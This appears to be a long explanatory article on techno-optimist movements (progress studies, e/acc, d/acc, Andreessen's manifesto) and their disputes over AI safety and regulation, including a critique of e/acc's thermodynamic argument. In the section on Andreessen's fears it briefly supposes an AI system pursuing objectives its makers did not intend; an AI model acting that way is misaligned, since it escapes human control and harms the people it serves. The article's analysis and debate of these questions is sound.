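# Techno-optimist movements on AI safety and regulation

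## Who the techno-optimists are and what they dispute

Techno-optimism is the view that technological progress is the main driver of human welfare and that people should speed it up. The term covers several movements that developed after 2019, mostly in the United States and around the software industry. Their members broadly agree that nearly everyone was poor until science, industry and trade changed that in the last two or three centuries. They also complain that governments, universities and much of the public now obstruct new technology too readily.

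Techno-optimists disagree about artificial intelligence. Some regard it as the latest in a long line of useful machines. Others want all other technologies to advance faster but think AI is dangerous enough to need special care. They therefore also disagree about regulation, about who should be trusted with powerful systems, and about what government is for.

### From an essay in 2019 to election money in 2026

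Progress studies is the oldest of the currents. In July 2019 Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, and Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, published an essay in *The Atlantic* that called for a new field by that name. In the passage that Cowen reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *We need a new science of progress* (2019), they counted cultural and organisational advances as progress alongside economic and technical ones, and they wanted to speed progress up as well as explain it. Coyle (2019) described a flurry of indignation from scholars in response, many of whom pointed to the large existing literature. Technology Liberation Front's *What is Progress Studies?* (2019) was friendlier and held that the effort was worthwhile even if the science turned out inexact.

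The essay gave rise to a network of writers and funders in the San Francisco Bay Area, Washington and online, more than to a discipline. Collison keeps a list of the early responses, including a new magazine, *Works in Progress*, and pieces by the writer Jason Crawford and the economist Eli Dourado. Crawford has since become one of the movement's main spokesmen. He prefers to call it the progress movement, because "studies" makes it sound more academic than it is. He explained this in *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It’s a Constructive Dialogue!*, an email exchange in which he and Clara Collier, an editor with ties to the AI safety community, set out where the progress movement and effective altruism differ.

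Effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), began on Twitter in May 2022 with an announcement from an account called Beff Jezos. In December 2023 *Forbes* identified the account's owner as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google. Another founder still uses the pseudonym bayeslord. Nadia Asparouhova's *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, traces the movement to late-night voice chats during the pandemic, in which engineers at large technology companies complained about their employers under pseudonyms. The movement has no office or membership roll. Its supporters want AI and markets to develop with as little central control as possible. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) bases this position on thermodynamics. Well-known investors took up the label, including Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of the startup incubator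 Y Combinator.

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), then published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* on 16 October 2023 (Andreessen, 2023). The essay called for free markets in technology, opposed slowing AI, and named the e/acc founders among the movement's "patron saints". The firm returned to the essay on 1 January 2026, when it reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), the podcast episode in which the two partners discussed it.

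Six weeks after the manifesto, Vitalik Buterin published a long reply, *My techno-optimism*. Buterin co-founded Ethereum, which Fortune (2023) ranked as the world's second most valuable blockchain. Buterin (2023) agreed that delaying technology usually does great harm, but argued that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed. He called his alternative d/acc, for defensive acceleration (the "d" also stands for decentralisation and differential). He wants people to speed up technologies that favour defence and decentralisation over attack and central control. The idea is based in the Ethereum community, whose members are spread across many countries and meet at conferences.

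By 2025 and 2026, the argument had moved into policy groups and election spending. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that Caleb Watney and Alec Stapp founded in 2022, wants to improve state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions. The closely related "abundance" movement, whose best-known voices are the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson, aims to clear institutional obstacles to housing, clean energy and research. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of a new super PAC, Leading the Future, which took a harder line. Super PACs may spend without limit on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The strategists Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto run the group, which campaigns for one light set of federal rules in place of state AI laws. In September 2026, after a summer of security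 incidents involving AI agents, the heads of leading AI companies themselves called for slowing the most advanced AI development.

### The older accelerationism

The word "accelerationism" is older than e/acc. In the 1970s the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari asked whether the way past capitalism was to push its dissolving effects further instead of resisting them. Nick Land, a British philosopher, developed the idea in the 1990s with the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit at the University of Warwick. Land described capitalism as a process that runs by itself, breaks up every social order it meets and ends in machine intelligence that surpasses humanity and does away with it. He did not see that ending as a reason to stop. The critic Benjamin Noys, an opponent, later supplied the name, as Noys (2025) recalls in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*. In the 2010s a left-wing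 branch hoped to use capitalist technology to get beyond capitalism, while Land turned to a politics that rejects equality and democracy. The founders of e/acc took from Land the picture of capitalism as a form of intelligence, which Jezos and bayeslord credit to him in a footnote, and the expectation of a "technocapital singularity". They dropped most of the rest, replacing French theory with physics and the break-up of the existing order with the growth of civilisation. Andreessen went further and reversed Land's view, borrowing the phrase "techno-capital machine" but insisting that the machine works for us. Veterans of the older scene were unimpressed. In Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), one of them called e/acc "a centrist accelerationism", and found it funny that Tan confirmed this by objecting that he was a moderate Democrat who cared about human abundance.

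Tan's protest does not quite fit the founding text, in which Jezos and bayeslord say they have no particular allegiance to biological life. So Land's indifference to the human species persists among the founders, though it is weaker among the investors who adopted their label.

Violent far-right groups also call themselves accelerationist, by which they mean that attacks on minorities will hasten a racial conflict and the collapse of the state. That usage is unrelated to e/acc, whose supporters want more commerce and more computing. Noys treats both as signs that right-wing accelerationism persists, but he is tracing a habit of thought and points to no shared members or aims.

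### The terms of the argument

AI safety is research and policy meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including loss of human control over them. An important part of it concerns existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Both ideas circulated for years among a small number of people. Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute turned to the dangers of AI in 2005. In 2006, he and the economist Robin Hanson started a blog that led to LessWrong, the forum where much of the early discussion took place.

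Many of the same people took part in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and calculation. Crawford presents its history as one chain of reasoning, from giving to the very poor, to caring about people in the far future, to preventing extinction. Collier objects that these strands were separate from the start. By her account, between about 2007 and 2009, Oxford philosophers were promoting donations to fight global poverty, the founders of the charity evaluator GiveWell independently settled on the same cause, and Yudkowsky was debating Hanson about superintelligent machines. Her objection has some weight because techno-optimists often attack EA as a single doctrine, while her account implies that a person can accept its calculations about malaria and reject its forecasts about AI.

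AI safety stopped being a niche subject after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause work on anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI. Asparouhova describes e/acc supporters as reacting to technologists who worried in public about their own work before it had done demonstrable harm, and the movement's name is a jab at effective altruism. She thinks e/acc caught on with technologists who work on other things because of a broader fear that public worry about the whole tech industry had become entrenched enough to stifle it, not because of the dispute over AI.

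The letter also shows why the term "frontier model" is hard to apply consistently. It means an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time, so the systems it covers change every few months. GPT-4, the letter's threshold, was at the frontier when the letter was written, but many later models have surpassed it. Anyone writing a law about frontier models has to set a similar threshold and decide how to update it.

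Much of the fight over regulation is about who bears the burden of proof. The precautionary principle has several versions, of varying strength, and people on both sides tend not to say which one they mean. Under the weak form, which governments adopted in the Rio Declaration of 1992, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective protection against serious harm. This lets regulators act early but doesn't settle who must prove what. Under the strong form, innovators must show that a product is safe before using or selling it. Under permissionless innovation, a phrase that the policy analyst Adam Thierer made popular, people may instead experiment freely unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow, and society deals with most problems as they appear.

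Andreessen lists the precautionary principle among his enemies without separating its weak and strong forms. Crawford favours thorough testing of AI models before release but opposes any agency that would hold them back until they are "proven safe". He therefore accepts something close to the weak form and rejects the strong one. Many people in AI safety would do the same, though they would disagree with him about how much testing is enough and who should check it.

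Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, which avoids having to choose between faster and slower progress overall. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term, and Collier was struck by how much the assumptions in Bostrom's essay differ from today's. He thought bans would not work, and suggested that people might have to build advanced AI sooner so that it could protect them from self-replicating nanotechnology. Collier's own examples of protective technologies are screening of synthetic DNA, monitoring of wastewater for viruses, and germicidal ultraviolet light. Crawford agrees that people can steer technology, but complains that he hears people praise the idea in the abstract far more often than they work out, field by field, which inventions will help and which will harm. Without that work, he says, the idea turns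 into calls to slow or stop a whole field.

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the established firms it is meant to govern. Techno-optimists allege it when a large AI company asks for rules, as OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman did before the US Senate in 2023. The charge is hard to test from the outside because companies that fear their own products and companies that want to burden smaller rivals might well ask for similar laws. A company can also have both motives.

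### Overlapping members and four questions

None of these currents has a fixed membership, and a label in a social-media profile is weak evidence of what someone thinks. The people Buterin thanked for comments on his essay included Dourado, from the progress movement; Sriram Krishnan, then a partner at Andreessen's firm; Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; and Jaan Tallinn, a large donor to AI safety. A year later Buterin, Hanson and Dourado (2024, *d/acc closing panel*) shared a stage at a summit on defensive acceleration. Hanson had earlier argued with Yudkowsky about superintelligence. Funding also crosses these divisions, as Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in effective altruism, has paid for work on innovation policy. Collier says that many effective altruists are at heart "temporarily embarrassed techno-optimists".

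Some critics conclude that the ideas hardly matter. Molly White, in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, calls both effective altruism and e/acc a thin philosophical veneer on Silicon Valley's usual impulses. She could be right about many of the people who use these labels. But self-interest alone doesn't easily explain why Buterin and Andreessen, both rich from technology, came to such different conclusions about it. It is more useful to ask the same four questions about each text, law and campaign, and to see whether the answers are consistent.

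- **How does the current reason?** Crawford says effective altruists will trust a model even when its result offends intuition, while his own side prefers the historical record and market trial and error. On AI he invokes Knightian uncertainty, a state in which people know too little to assign probabilities at all, and so he distrusts any figure for the chance of catastrophe. Collier shares the distrust of the figures. She does not accept the refusal to forecast, because the case for worry rests on existing systems and on the next few years or decades. To say that nobody can tell whether AI will transform everything soon or leave the world much as it was for centuries is, she thinks, a very strong claim in itself. She seems to have the better of this exchange, although her point supports making rough forecasts and not any particular one.

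- **What are its politics?** Self-description does not settle much here. Andreessen calls techno-optimism a material philosophy and not a political one. An informal Twitter poll of e/acc supporters, which Asparouhova cites, split about evenly between left and right. Crawford counts libertarians, "supply-side progressives" and right-leaning advocates of "American dynamism" in his own movement. Votes, donations and positions on actual bills are better evidence.

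- **Which institutions does it want to build or remove?** People who all complain about bureaucracy can want opposite things from it. The Institute for Progress has worked with the National Science Foundation, a federal agency, to design and test new ways of funding research. Crawford opposes new agencies with power to approve AI systems before release, and opposes licences for computing clusters or for training runs. Andreessen names bureaucracy itself as an enemy, and in the same manifesto asks for a militarily strong America, which presumably needs a good deal of it.

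- **Who should handle the risk from AI?** The e/acc founders have denied that they oppose safety work. Bayeslord called it valuable "reliability engineering", a job for the people who build the systems. Crawford would add company commitments to tighten safeguards as models grow more capable, and better defences against pandemics and cyberattacks whatever their source. Andreessen's manifesto is more concerned with the danger of delay, since he holds that any slowing of AI will cost lives. Buterin thinks AI differs in kind from earlier technologies and that the pursuit of profit will not find the safe directions by itself, so people have to choose them.

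## Effective accelerationism: the 2022 argument from thermodynamics

Most techno-optimists argue that because technology made people richer and healthier before, it will probably do so again. The founders of e/acc argued from physics instead. In their Notes of July 2022, Jezos and bayeslord started with how matter behaves when energy flows through it and ended by opposing heavy regulation of AI. They described the text as quickly put together, and it is loosely argued in places, but it is the closest thing the movement has to a founding argument.

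### The argument in seven steps

The Notes are a string of short points, which fit together roughly as follows.

1. When energy flows through matter, the matter rearranges itself to capture more free energy (energy that can do useful work) and turn it into entropy, which is roughly disorder. The physicist Jeremy England called this dissipative adaptation. The universe therefore "exponentially favors" futures in which matter has done more of it.
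2. Life replicates because more copies consume more free energy. Evolution is a special case of dissipative adaptation.
3. Intelligence is the same adaptation on a shorter timescale, since it lets organisms notice patterns that help them find resources. Consciousness appears once intelligence grows large enough.
4. Firms and states are "meta-organisms" composed of many agents. Capitalism moves resources to the ones that are useful to civilisation, so capitalism is itself a form of intelligence.
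5. Adaptation needs variety. The support for this step is a result in population genetics, Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection.
6. Central control fails. Officials see only part of a chaotic system and use models simple enough for people to read, and corruption at the top damages everything below it. Officials also suppress variety because it makes their job harder.
7. Markets should therefore find out what a new technology is good for. Heavy regulation reduces variety and slows the advance of civilisation.

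The founders, Jezos and bayeslord, accept that human beings have no special place in this chain. They disclaim any particular allegiance to biological life and argue that intelligence must move into non-biological material to spread to the stars. They consider working directly on this one of the best things a person can do. They compare attachment to the human form with the old belief that the Sun goes round the Earth, and argue that humans would never have evolved if every ancestral species had feared its own offshoots.

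"Notes on e/acc principles and tenets" also addresses the worry that humanity's successors might be "zombies", intelligent machines with no inner experience. It claims that such machines would be at a thermodynamic disadvantage against conscious ones, but gives no argument for this. If the claim is false, the future the document advocates could be full of activity that nobody experiences.

### What Crooks and England proved

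Step 1 matters most, because without it the rest is a fairly ordinary argument for markets. The Notes derive it from a "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem", a name that combines two different results. Christopher Jarzynski and Gavin Crooks found relations that hold exactly, however hard an outside force drives a system. *Colloquium. Quantum Fluctuation Relations* (2010) points out that the fluctuation-dissipation theorem holds only for small disturbances. The error does little harm, because the argument depends on the exact relations.

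To illustrate the theorem that he published in 1999, Crooks, in *Entropy production fluctuation theorem and the nonequilibrium work relation*, describes gas in a cylinder whose walls let heat through. A piston moves in at a steady rate and compresses the gas. Each repetition produces a slightly different amount of entropy, because the molecules start out in different positions. In the reverse process the gas starts at the smaller volume and the piston moves out at the same rate. The two sets of runs obey

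$$\frac{P_F(+\omega)}{P_R(-\omega)} = e^{\omega}$$

Here $\omega$ is the entropy produced in one run, in units that set Boltzmann's constant to 1. $P_F(+\omega)$ is the probability that a forward run produces that amount, and $P_R(-\omega)$ is the probability that a reverse run removes the same amount. For $\omega = 10$, the first probability is about 22,000 times the second. For everyday objects, $\omega$ is so large that nobody sees the reversal.

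Crooks's theorem implies that a process that produces a lot of entropy is very unlikely to run in reverse. But it compares a process only with its own reversal. If a society can take either of two paths, the theorem gives the odds of each path against the same path run backwards. It does not give the odds of one path against the other, which are needed to support a claim about which futures are more likely.

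England, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied similar reasoning to things that copy themselves. England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, derived a minimum for the heat that a replicator gives off. In the compact form that he published a year later, the bound is

$$\Delta s_{tot} \ge \ln\frac{g}{\delta}$$

where $\Delta s_{tot}$ is the total entropy produced when one replicator makes one copy, $g$ is the rate at which each replicator makes copies, and $\delta$ is the rate at which a copy falls back into the exact ingredients it came from.

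England gives the example of a self-copying RNA molecule that doubles in an hour and has a half-life of about four years. The ratio $g/\delta$ is then about 35,000, and its logarithm is about 10.5. England calculates from this that the copying reaction must release at least 7 kilocalories of heat per mole, and it actually releases roughly 10. For DNA, which has a half-life of some 30 million years, the same calculation gives a minimum of 16 kilocalories. The reaction can't supply that much, so DNA could not copy itself at that speed by that route.

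The bound is thus the minimum heat a replicator must release to copy itself, and it rises with the replicator's speed and durability. It does not imply that matter is driven towards growth, since a replicator that released ten times as much heat would also satisfy the inequality and gain nothing by it.

Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, doubts that the inequality sets a minimum on the entropy that growth must produce. He objects to the use of $\delta$, the rate at which replicators revert to their ingredients. Real organisms hardly ever do this; they die and leave waste. He shows that a replicator cannot both multiply and revert at fixed rates per head, because the entropy produced per copy would then have to rise without limit as the population grew. One can replace $\delta$ with the ordinary death rate, but this makes the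 bound almost uninformative. *E. coli* die at a rate of about 5 in 10,000 per generation, which gives a minimum of 7.6 units of entropy per copy, while England estimates that a dividing bacterium actually produces 330 billion. Kolchinsky accepts the general theory that England used and objects only to this application of it.

### Which futures are likelier

The idea of dissipative adaptation comes from a later paper, and that paper does compare two different futures. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, consider a system that starts in condition I while some outside force keeps driving it. After a set time it may have reached condition II or condition III. They arrive at

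$$\ln\frac{\pi(\mathrm{I}\to\mathrm{II})}{\pi(\mathrm{I}\to\mathrm{III})} = \Delta\ln\Omega + \ln\frac{\pi^{rev}_{\mathrm{II}}}{\pi^{rev}_{\mathrm{III}}} + \Delta\Psi - \Delta\Phi$$

The left side is the logarithm of how much likelier II is than III, and each $\Delta$ means the value for II minus the value for III. The other symbols stand for four separate influences:

- $\Omega$ measures how many microscopic arrangements fit an outcome, so disorderly outcomes have an advantage.
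- $\pi^{rev}$ is the chance of returning to the start in the same time. A high value makes an outcome likelier, which sounds odd until one considers that a low barrier is easy to cross in both directions.
- $\Psi$ is the average entropy that the system gives off as heat on the way.
- $\Phi$ is a deduction for how much that heat varies from one run to the next.

Step 1 of the e/acc argument keeps only the $\Psi$ term. All else equal, an outcome that gives off 10 more units of entropy is about 22,000 times more likely, which is presumably where the word "exponentially" comes from. But if that outcome is also more orderly, so that its $\ln\Omega$ is lower by 15, the differences sum to −5 and it is about 150 times less likely than the alternative. Civilisations are highly ordered and take a great many steps to reach, so the omitted terms could easily outweigh $\Psi$.

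Perunov and colleagues state that they do not predict that a system will take the path of greatest average dissipation, and they give two reasons to doubt that the exact formula is useful. First, applying it requires the probabilities of reversal, which means knowing every transition rate in the system, and that is enough to simulate the system directly. Second, the averages depend on events too rare to measure. They avoid the second problem by averaging only over likely paths. They then claim a general tendency towards states that form through reliable absorption and release of energy, when other influences are held fixed.

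In the paper's simplest example, a particle sits in the middle of three positions, with a barrier on each side. The left barrier rises and falls while the right one stays fixed. If the barriers are ten times the thermal energy, the particle is about 150 times more likely to jump left than right at the best moment in the cycle, and only the jumps to the left give off heat. So the mechanism is real, but the energies had to be adjusted to make returning equally easy from both sides, which the paper calls a contrivance.

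Adaptation to a drive can even reverse. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (Marsh, 2022) describes a toy chemistry, simulated by Kachman, Owen and England, in which molecules absorbed a lot of work but finished in states that were worse at absorbing work than the earlier ones. Marsh also repeats a referee's warning that a path which absorbs work is more likely than its own reversal, but not necessarily more likely than quite different paths from the same starting point. England himself wrote in 2015 that dissipative adaptation should by then seem "too simple an idea to be true". A mathematics student quotes the passage in a comment on *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on LessWrong.

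That essay is the most thorough critique of e/acc's physics. It finds no error in England's derivation but examines where it applies. The theory covers only systems that receive high-grade energy from an outside source, as the Earth does from the sun. As far as anyone knows, nothing outside the universe supplies energy to it, so the theory does not cover the universe as a whole and can hardly show what the universe favours.

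Even on Earth the prediction is weak. A patch of soil turns sunlight into heat at much the same rate with or without a tree on it. Mercury is smaller than the Earth but closer to the Sun, so it receives about as much sunlight in total, and nothing lives there. A defender of e/acc could reply that civilisations release energy that would otherwise stay stored, such as the energy in uranium. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* grants this, but deliberate nuclear fission began only in the 1940s, so it cannot explain why complex life arose. On balance, the physics gives e/acc very little support. Thermodynamics permits civilisations to grow, and energy flow helps order to form under some conditions, but nobody can derive a forecast from this.

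### From likely to good

Even if the forecast were right and matter did tend towards ever larger civilisations, people would still need a reason to help it along. The Notes offer the "will of the universe", which Jezos and bayeslord aim to follow. A reader replied with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her body will return useful nutrients to the soil. The doctor may be right about the nutrients, but that doesn't justify letting her die.

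Mother Jones describes e/acc's supporters as believing that faster innovation is both a moral good and inevitable. These beliefs are hard to reconcile. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* points out that a person who falls out of an aeroplane cannot choose whether to obey gravity, so if people can choose to slow AI, the supposed law must be weak. A supporter might reply that only the destination is fixed and that human choices affect the date, but they would then have to explain why an earlier date is better, which they can't do with thermodynamics.

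Supporters have also argued online that values are a product of selection. They say that cultures that favour growth outlast those that don't, so in the long run what people consider good will converge on what survives. This may correctly predict which values will be common, but it doesn't show that those values are right. Conquest and slavery helped some societies expand for centuries, and few people now think this counts in favour of either practice.

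The argument also changes terms between its premise and its conclusion. In step 1 matter turns free energy into entropy, but the civilisations praised at the end turn it into "utility". If entropy were the goal, bacteria and cities would both be poor ways to pursue it. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* explains that tipping a mass of nutrients into a black hole the size of a collapsed star produces more entropy than any number of generations of *E. coli* could make by eating it. The founders would presumably reply that they want utility, not entropy. But no term in England's or Crooks's equations stands for utility, so the founders, like everyone else, have to bring in their own idea of what is worth having.

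People outside the movement also infer what should happen from what physical systems tend to do. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026), which has no evident connection to e/acc, discusses the danger that computing will overload the biosphere. Its answer to whether growth should therefore stop is "an unequivocal no", on the ground that open systems naturally evolve to increase the flow of energy. But a forest fire also increases the flow of energy, so this tendency alone doesn't show that growth should continue.

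### Fisher's theorem and losses that are final

Step 5 turns from physics to biology. Fisher's theorem, which dates from 1930, links the speed of adaptation to variety. In the simplest case, a population with several types that breed true, the gain in one generation is

$$\Delta\bar{w} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(w)}{\bar{w}}$$

where $w$ is fitness, the average number of offspring that each member of a type leaves, $\bar{w}$ is the mean fitness of the population, and $\mathrm{Var}(w)$ is the variance, a measure of how far fitness differs between members.

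If a population has two equally common types with fitness 1.0 and 1.2, its mean fitness is 1.1. Each type lies 0.1 from the mean, so the variance is 0.01 and the predicted gain in mean fitness is 0.01/1.1, or about 0.009. A direct calculation gives the same result. After one generation the fitter type makes up 0.6/1.1 of the population, or 54.5 per cent, and the new mean is 1.109. If both types had fitness 1.1, the mean would start at the same value but never rise. Jezos and bayeslord are right that selection requires differences.

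But selection also removes those differences. After ten generations the fitter type makes up about 86 per cent of this population and the variance has halved. Once the slower type is gone, improvement stops until a new mutation appears. Market competition can also remove variety when one firm buys or outlasts the others. Someone who valued variety for Fisher's reasons might well want strong competition law, which is a form of top-down control.

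The theorem leaves out the risk of extinction, which matters more for AI. Suppose both types rely on a practice that carries a 1 per cent risk, every generation, of killing the entire population. As long as the population survives, every number in the example stays the same. Mean fitness still rises by 0.009, because the risk is the same for both types. Yet the chance of surviving a hundred generations is only 37 per cent. Growth rates can stay high until the population dies out, and then no variety is left from which to recover.

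People concerned about existential risk fear losses of this kind. Fisher's theorem is not evidence for or against that concern. His own version covers only the part of the change in fitness that selection causes directly, and he treated a worsening environment separately.

Another difficulty in applying the theorem to companies is that a firm's fitness is its ability to survive and grow. Firms often grow by serving customers, but they can also grow by leaving other people to pay for their accidents. Variety among firms would then help them adapt faster toward shifting costs onto others.

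### The argument without the physics

A better argument for effective accelerationism rests on the claims that regulators do not know enough and that control over AI concentrates power. It does not depend on the thermodynamics or the genetics.

The first claim against central planning comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among millions of people and no office can collect it. Jezos and bayeslord restate this in terms of control engineering. They argue that information gets lost on its way up a hierarchy, the system changes while officials are studying it, and officials' simple models miss the side effects of their own rules. The argument fits AI rather well. Rules written around the models of early 2023 would have targeted products that were soon obsolete, and few people foresaw how the public would use those products.

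The knowledge argument is a strong reason not to let an agency decide in advance which uses of AI are worthwhile. It is a much weaker reason against making developers test their most capable models and publish the results, since that adds to what everyone knows. Developers themselves often cannot predict what a new model will be able to do. Markets handle ignorance through trial and error, which works well where people can survive the errors and learn from them. E/acc and its opponents disagree about whether advanced AI is such a case, and the knowledge argument can't settle that disagreement.

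The claim about power starts from the observation that a hierarchy fails badly when its leaders are corrupt. If a government licenses the most powerful AI systems, whoever captures the licensing office controls them all. The same is true if a few approved companies hold the only capable models. People can fear this without believing in any cosmic tendency, and Buterin, who rejects much of e/acc, shares the fear.

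However, leaving companies alone may not spread power, because training a leading model costs so much that only a handful of firms can do it, with or without regulation. The usual remedy is to publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can run it. This weakens central control, but it also gives the model to people who want to attack others, and no one can recall the copies. Supporters of open release have to argue that it will help defenders more than attackers, and the Notes do not address this.

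### Guillaume Verdon and the "Second Amendment for AI"

Guillaume Verdon's later public arguments have relied more on this fear of concentrated power, though he kept the cosmic language. Born in Montreal, he trained in mathematics and physics and worked on quantum machine learning at Google before founding Extropic with Trevor McCourt in 2022. The company designs AI chips whose bits take the value 0 or 1 at random with set probabilities, whereas ordinary chips suppress randomness. Extropic had raised about $14 million in its first funding round by the time *Forbes* revealed his identity.

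Verdon began appearing on podcasts under his own name and debating opponents, including Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the AI safety company Conjecture. Much of his message was meant to raise morale. In *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, Joe Lonsdale, a venture capitalist who sympathises with Verdon, says he started e/acc as a "cultural counterforce" to people who spread distrust of technology. Lonsdale argues that hopeful science fiction came before the space age and the digital age, and that darker stories have since soured the public on progress. On this view, e/acc is an attempt to change the stories. Lonsdale also presents e/acc as compatible with religion and other ethical systems. That is hard to reconcile with a text that takes its purpose from the will of the universe, but it makes sense for a movement that wants members.

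Guillaume Verdon discussed the political side of e/acc in an interview with the libertarian magazine *Reason* in late 2024, after California's governor had vetoed an AI safety bill that e/acc supporters opposed. The interview, titled *Guillaume Verdon*, describes his company's aim as ensuring that AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work, arrives soon and stays beyond the control of any single corporation or government. Verdon and his hosts also discussed why open-source AI should go unregulated and whether the United States needs a "Second Amendment for AI".

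The comparison is with the constitutional right to keep and bear arms, which many Americans defend as a check on tyranny. Applied to AI, it would mean that citizens need capable systems of their own because governments and large companies will certainly have them. This is easier to grasp than dissipative adaptation, and it addresses a danger that people in AI safety also take seriously. But the analogy is awkward for e/acc because it treats AI as a weapon. American law allows private ownership of rifles, heavily restricts machine guns and does not let anyone own a nuclear bomb. A similar right to AI would leave open which systems resemble a rifle, which is most of the dispute over frontier models. A person with a good computer at home is also not much of a check on someone with a data centre, unless the hardware becomes far cheaper. Extropic hopes to make it cheaper, so Verdon has a commercial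 interest in the outcome, though that doesn't make him wrong.

He still used the older language. Reason quotes a post in which Beff Jezos told rivals that they were building an artificial god in the human image, while his side was building a conduit for "the thermodynamic god that created us". It is hard to tell how literally he meant this. The launch announcement, which The New Atlantis reproduces, had called e/acc a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere", and several people replied by asking what it was. In *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a discussion on an effective altruist forum, one participant had assumed that e/acc was ironic. A critic of the movement replied that most supporters seem earnest and think of themselves as the good guys.

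### Organisation and the "right to compute"

The same critic concedes that e/acc is influential on Twitter but thinks it has few concrete achievements. This looks right for legislation. The movement has no known lobbying body or model bill of its own, and its ideas have spread mainly through people who already had money and organisations, above all Andreessen.

The nearest thing to an e/acc statute is a "right to compute" law, the first of which Montana passed in 2025. Under its Right to Compute Act, the state may restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources only where this is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, a standard that American courts otherwise reserve for fundamental rights. This puts the burden of proof on the government, much as supporters of permissionless innovation want. The act also requires a risk management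 policy wherever an AI system controls critical infrastructure, which fits poorly with the contempt for top-down control expressed in the Notes.

The act's known backers came from outside e/acc, although it clearly resembles a Second Amendment for AI. Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican state senator with a record of bills on digital privacy, sponsored it, and the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank in Montana, campaigned for it. Neither Verdon nor bayeslord is known to have drafted or lobbied for it. Libertarians in the American West had distrusted government control over private property long before e/acc existed, and they could have reached the idea without its argument from thermodynamics.

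## Andreessen's manifesto and the history of nuclear power

Marc Andreessen reached much the same conclusions as the founders of e/acc, but he argued from economic history and had a far larger audience. "Why AI Will Save the World", which a16z published in June 2023, answered specific fears about AI. "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published that October, defended technology and markets in general. Andreessen also warned against repeating the failure to build nuclear power on a large scale, which he considers perhaps the most catastrophic mistake of his lifetime. Economists and engineers have studied that failure closely, so his main historical example can be checked against data.

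### Five fears about AI

Andreessen told the technology writer Ben Thompson that he wrote the June essay because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*). The essay opens with the benefits of AI and a history of panics over earlier inventions. Andreessen then divides supporters of regulation into Baptists and Bootleggers. The names come from American Prohibition, when Baptists wanted to ban alcohol on moral grounds and bootleggers got rich by selling it illegally. He thinks people who sincerely worry about AI provide cover for companies that want rules to protect them from competitors. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 American banking law. Reformers promised that it would deal with banks that were "too big to fail", but he points out that the same banks have since become much larger.

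Andreessen accepts that motives don't settle the matter, so he turns to the fears themselves. The most serious is that AI will kill everyone, which he calls a "category error". He argues that living things have drives because evolution made them compete to survive, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, so it can't want anything, any more than a toaster can. He also calls the fear unscientific, because nobody has told him what evidence would refute it.

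Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply from another venture-capital firm, objects that this one sentence contains many questionable assumptions. The objection is fair. A chess program is not alive and has no desires, but it still finds moves that defeat its opponent. To be dangerous, an AI system would only need to be good at reaching an objective its makers did not intend. Evolution produces this kind of behaviour, and Andreessen does not show that training cannot. His demand for a testable hypothesis is reasonable, but it applies equally to his own forecast that AI will never turn on people.

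He then returns to motives, writing that some researchers are paid to worry, some inventors exaggerate the danger of their work to make it sound important, and the rest have formed something like an apocalyptic cult. Even if all of this were true, it would explain why people hold a belief without showing that it is false.

The next fear is that AI will damage society through hate speech and misinformation. Andreessen treats "AI alignment" as the name for this concern and predicts that it will lead to censorship, as he thinks social media moderation did. He has the history of the term wrong, because researchers who worried about losing control of advanced AI were using it years earlier for the problem of making a system pursue the aims people intend. His question about whose values a system should follow is still a good one, and those researchers have not agreed on an answer.

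On jobs, Andreessen argues that automation lowers prices, which leaves people with money to spend on other things and so creates new work. On inequality, he argues that the owners of a technology make the most money by selling it to everyone. Both arguments describe the last two centuries fairly well. In the manifesto he extends the jobs argument with David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, which implies that people will have something worth selling even if machines do everything better, but not that they will earn enough from it to live on.

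Andreessen accepts only one of the five fears, that AI will help bad people do bad things. He proposes that the police enforce existing laws against hacking, theft and terrorism, and that defenders use AI to protect computer networks and guard against biological attack. Vitalik Buterin later made this kind of defence the centre of his own programme. Existing law is the weaker remedy because prosecution comes after the harm, doesn't deter people who expect to die or escape, and does little about accidents.

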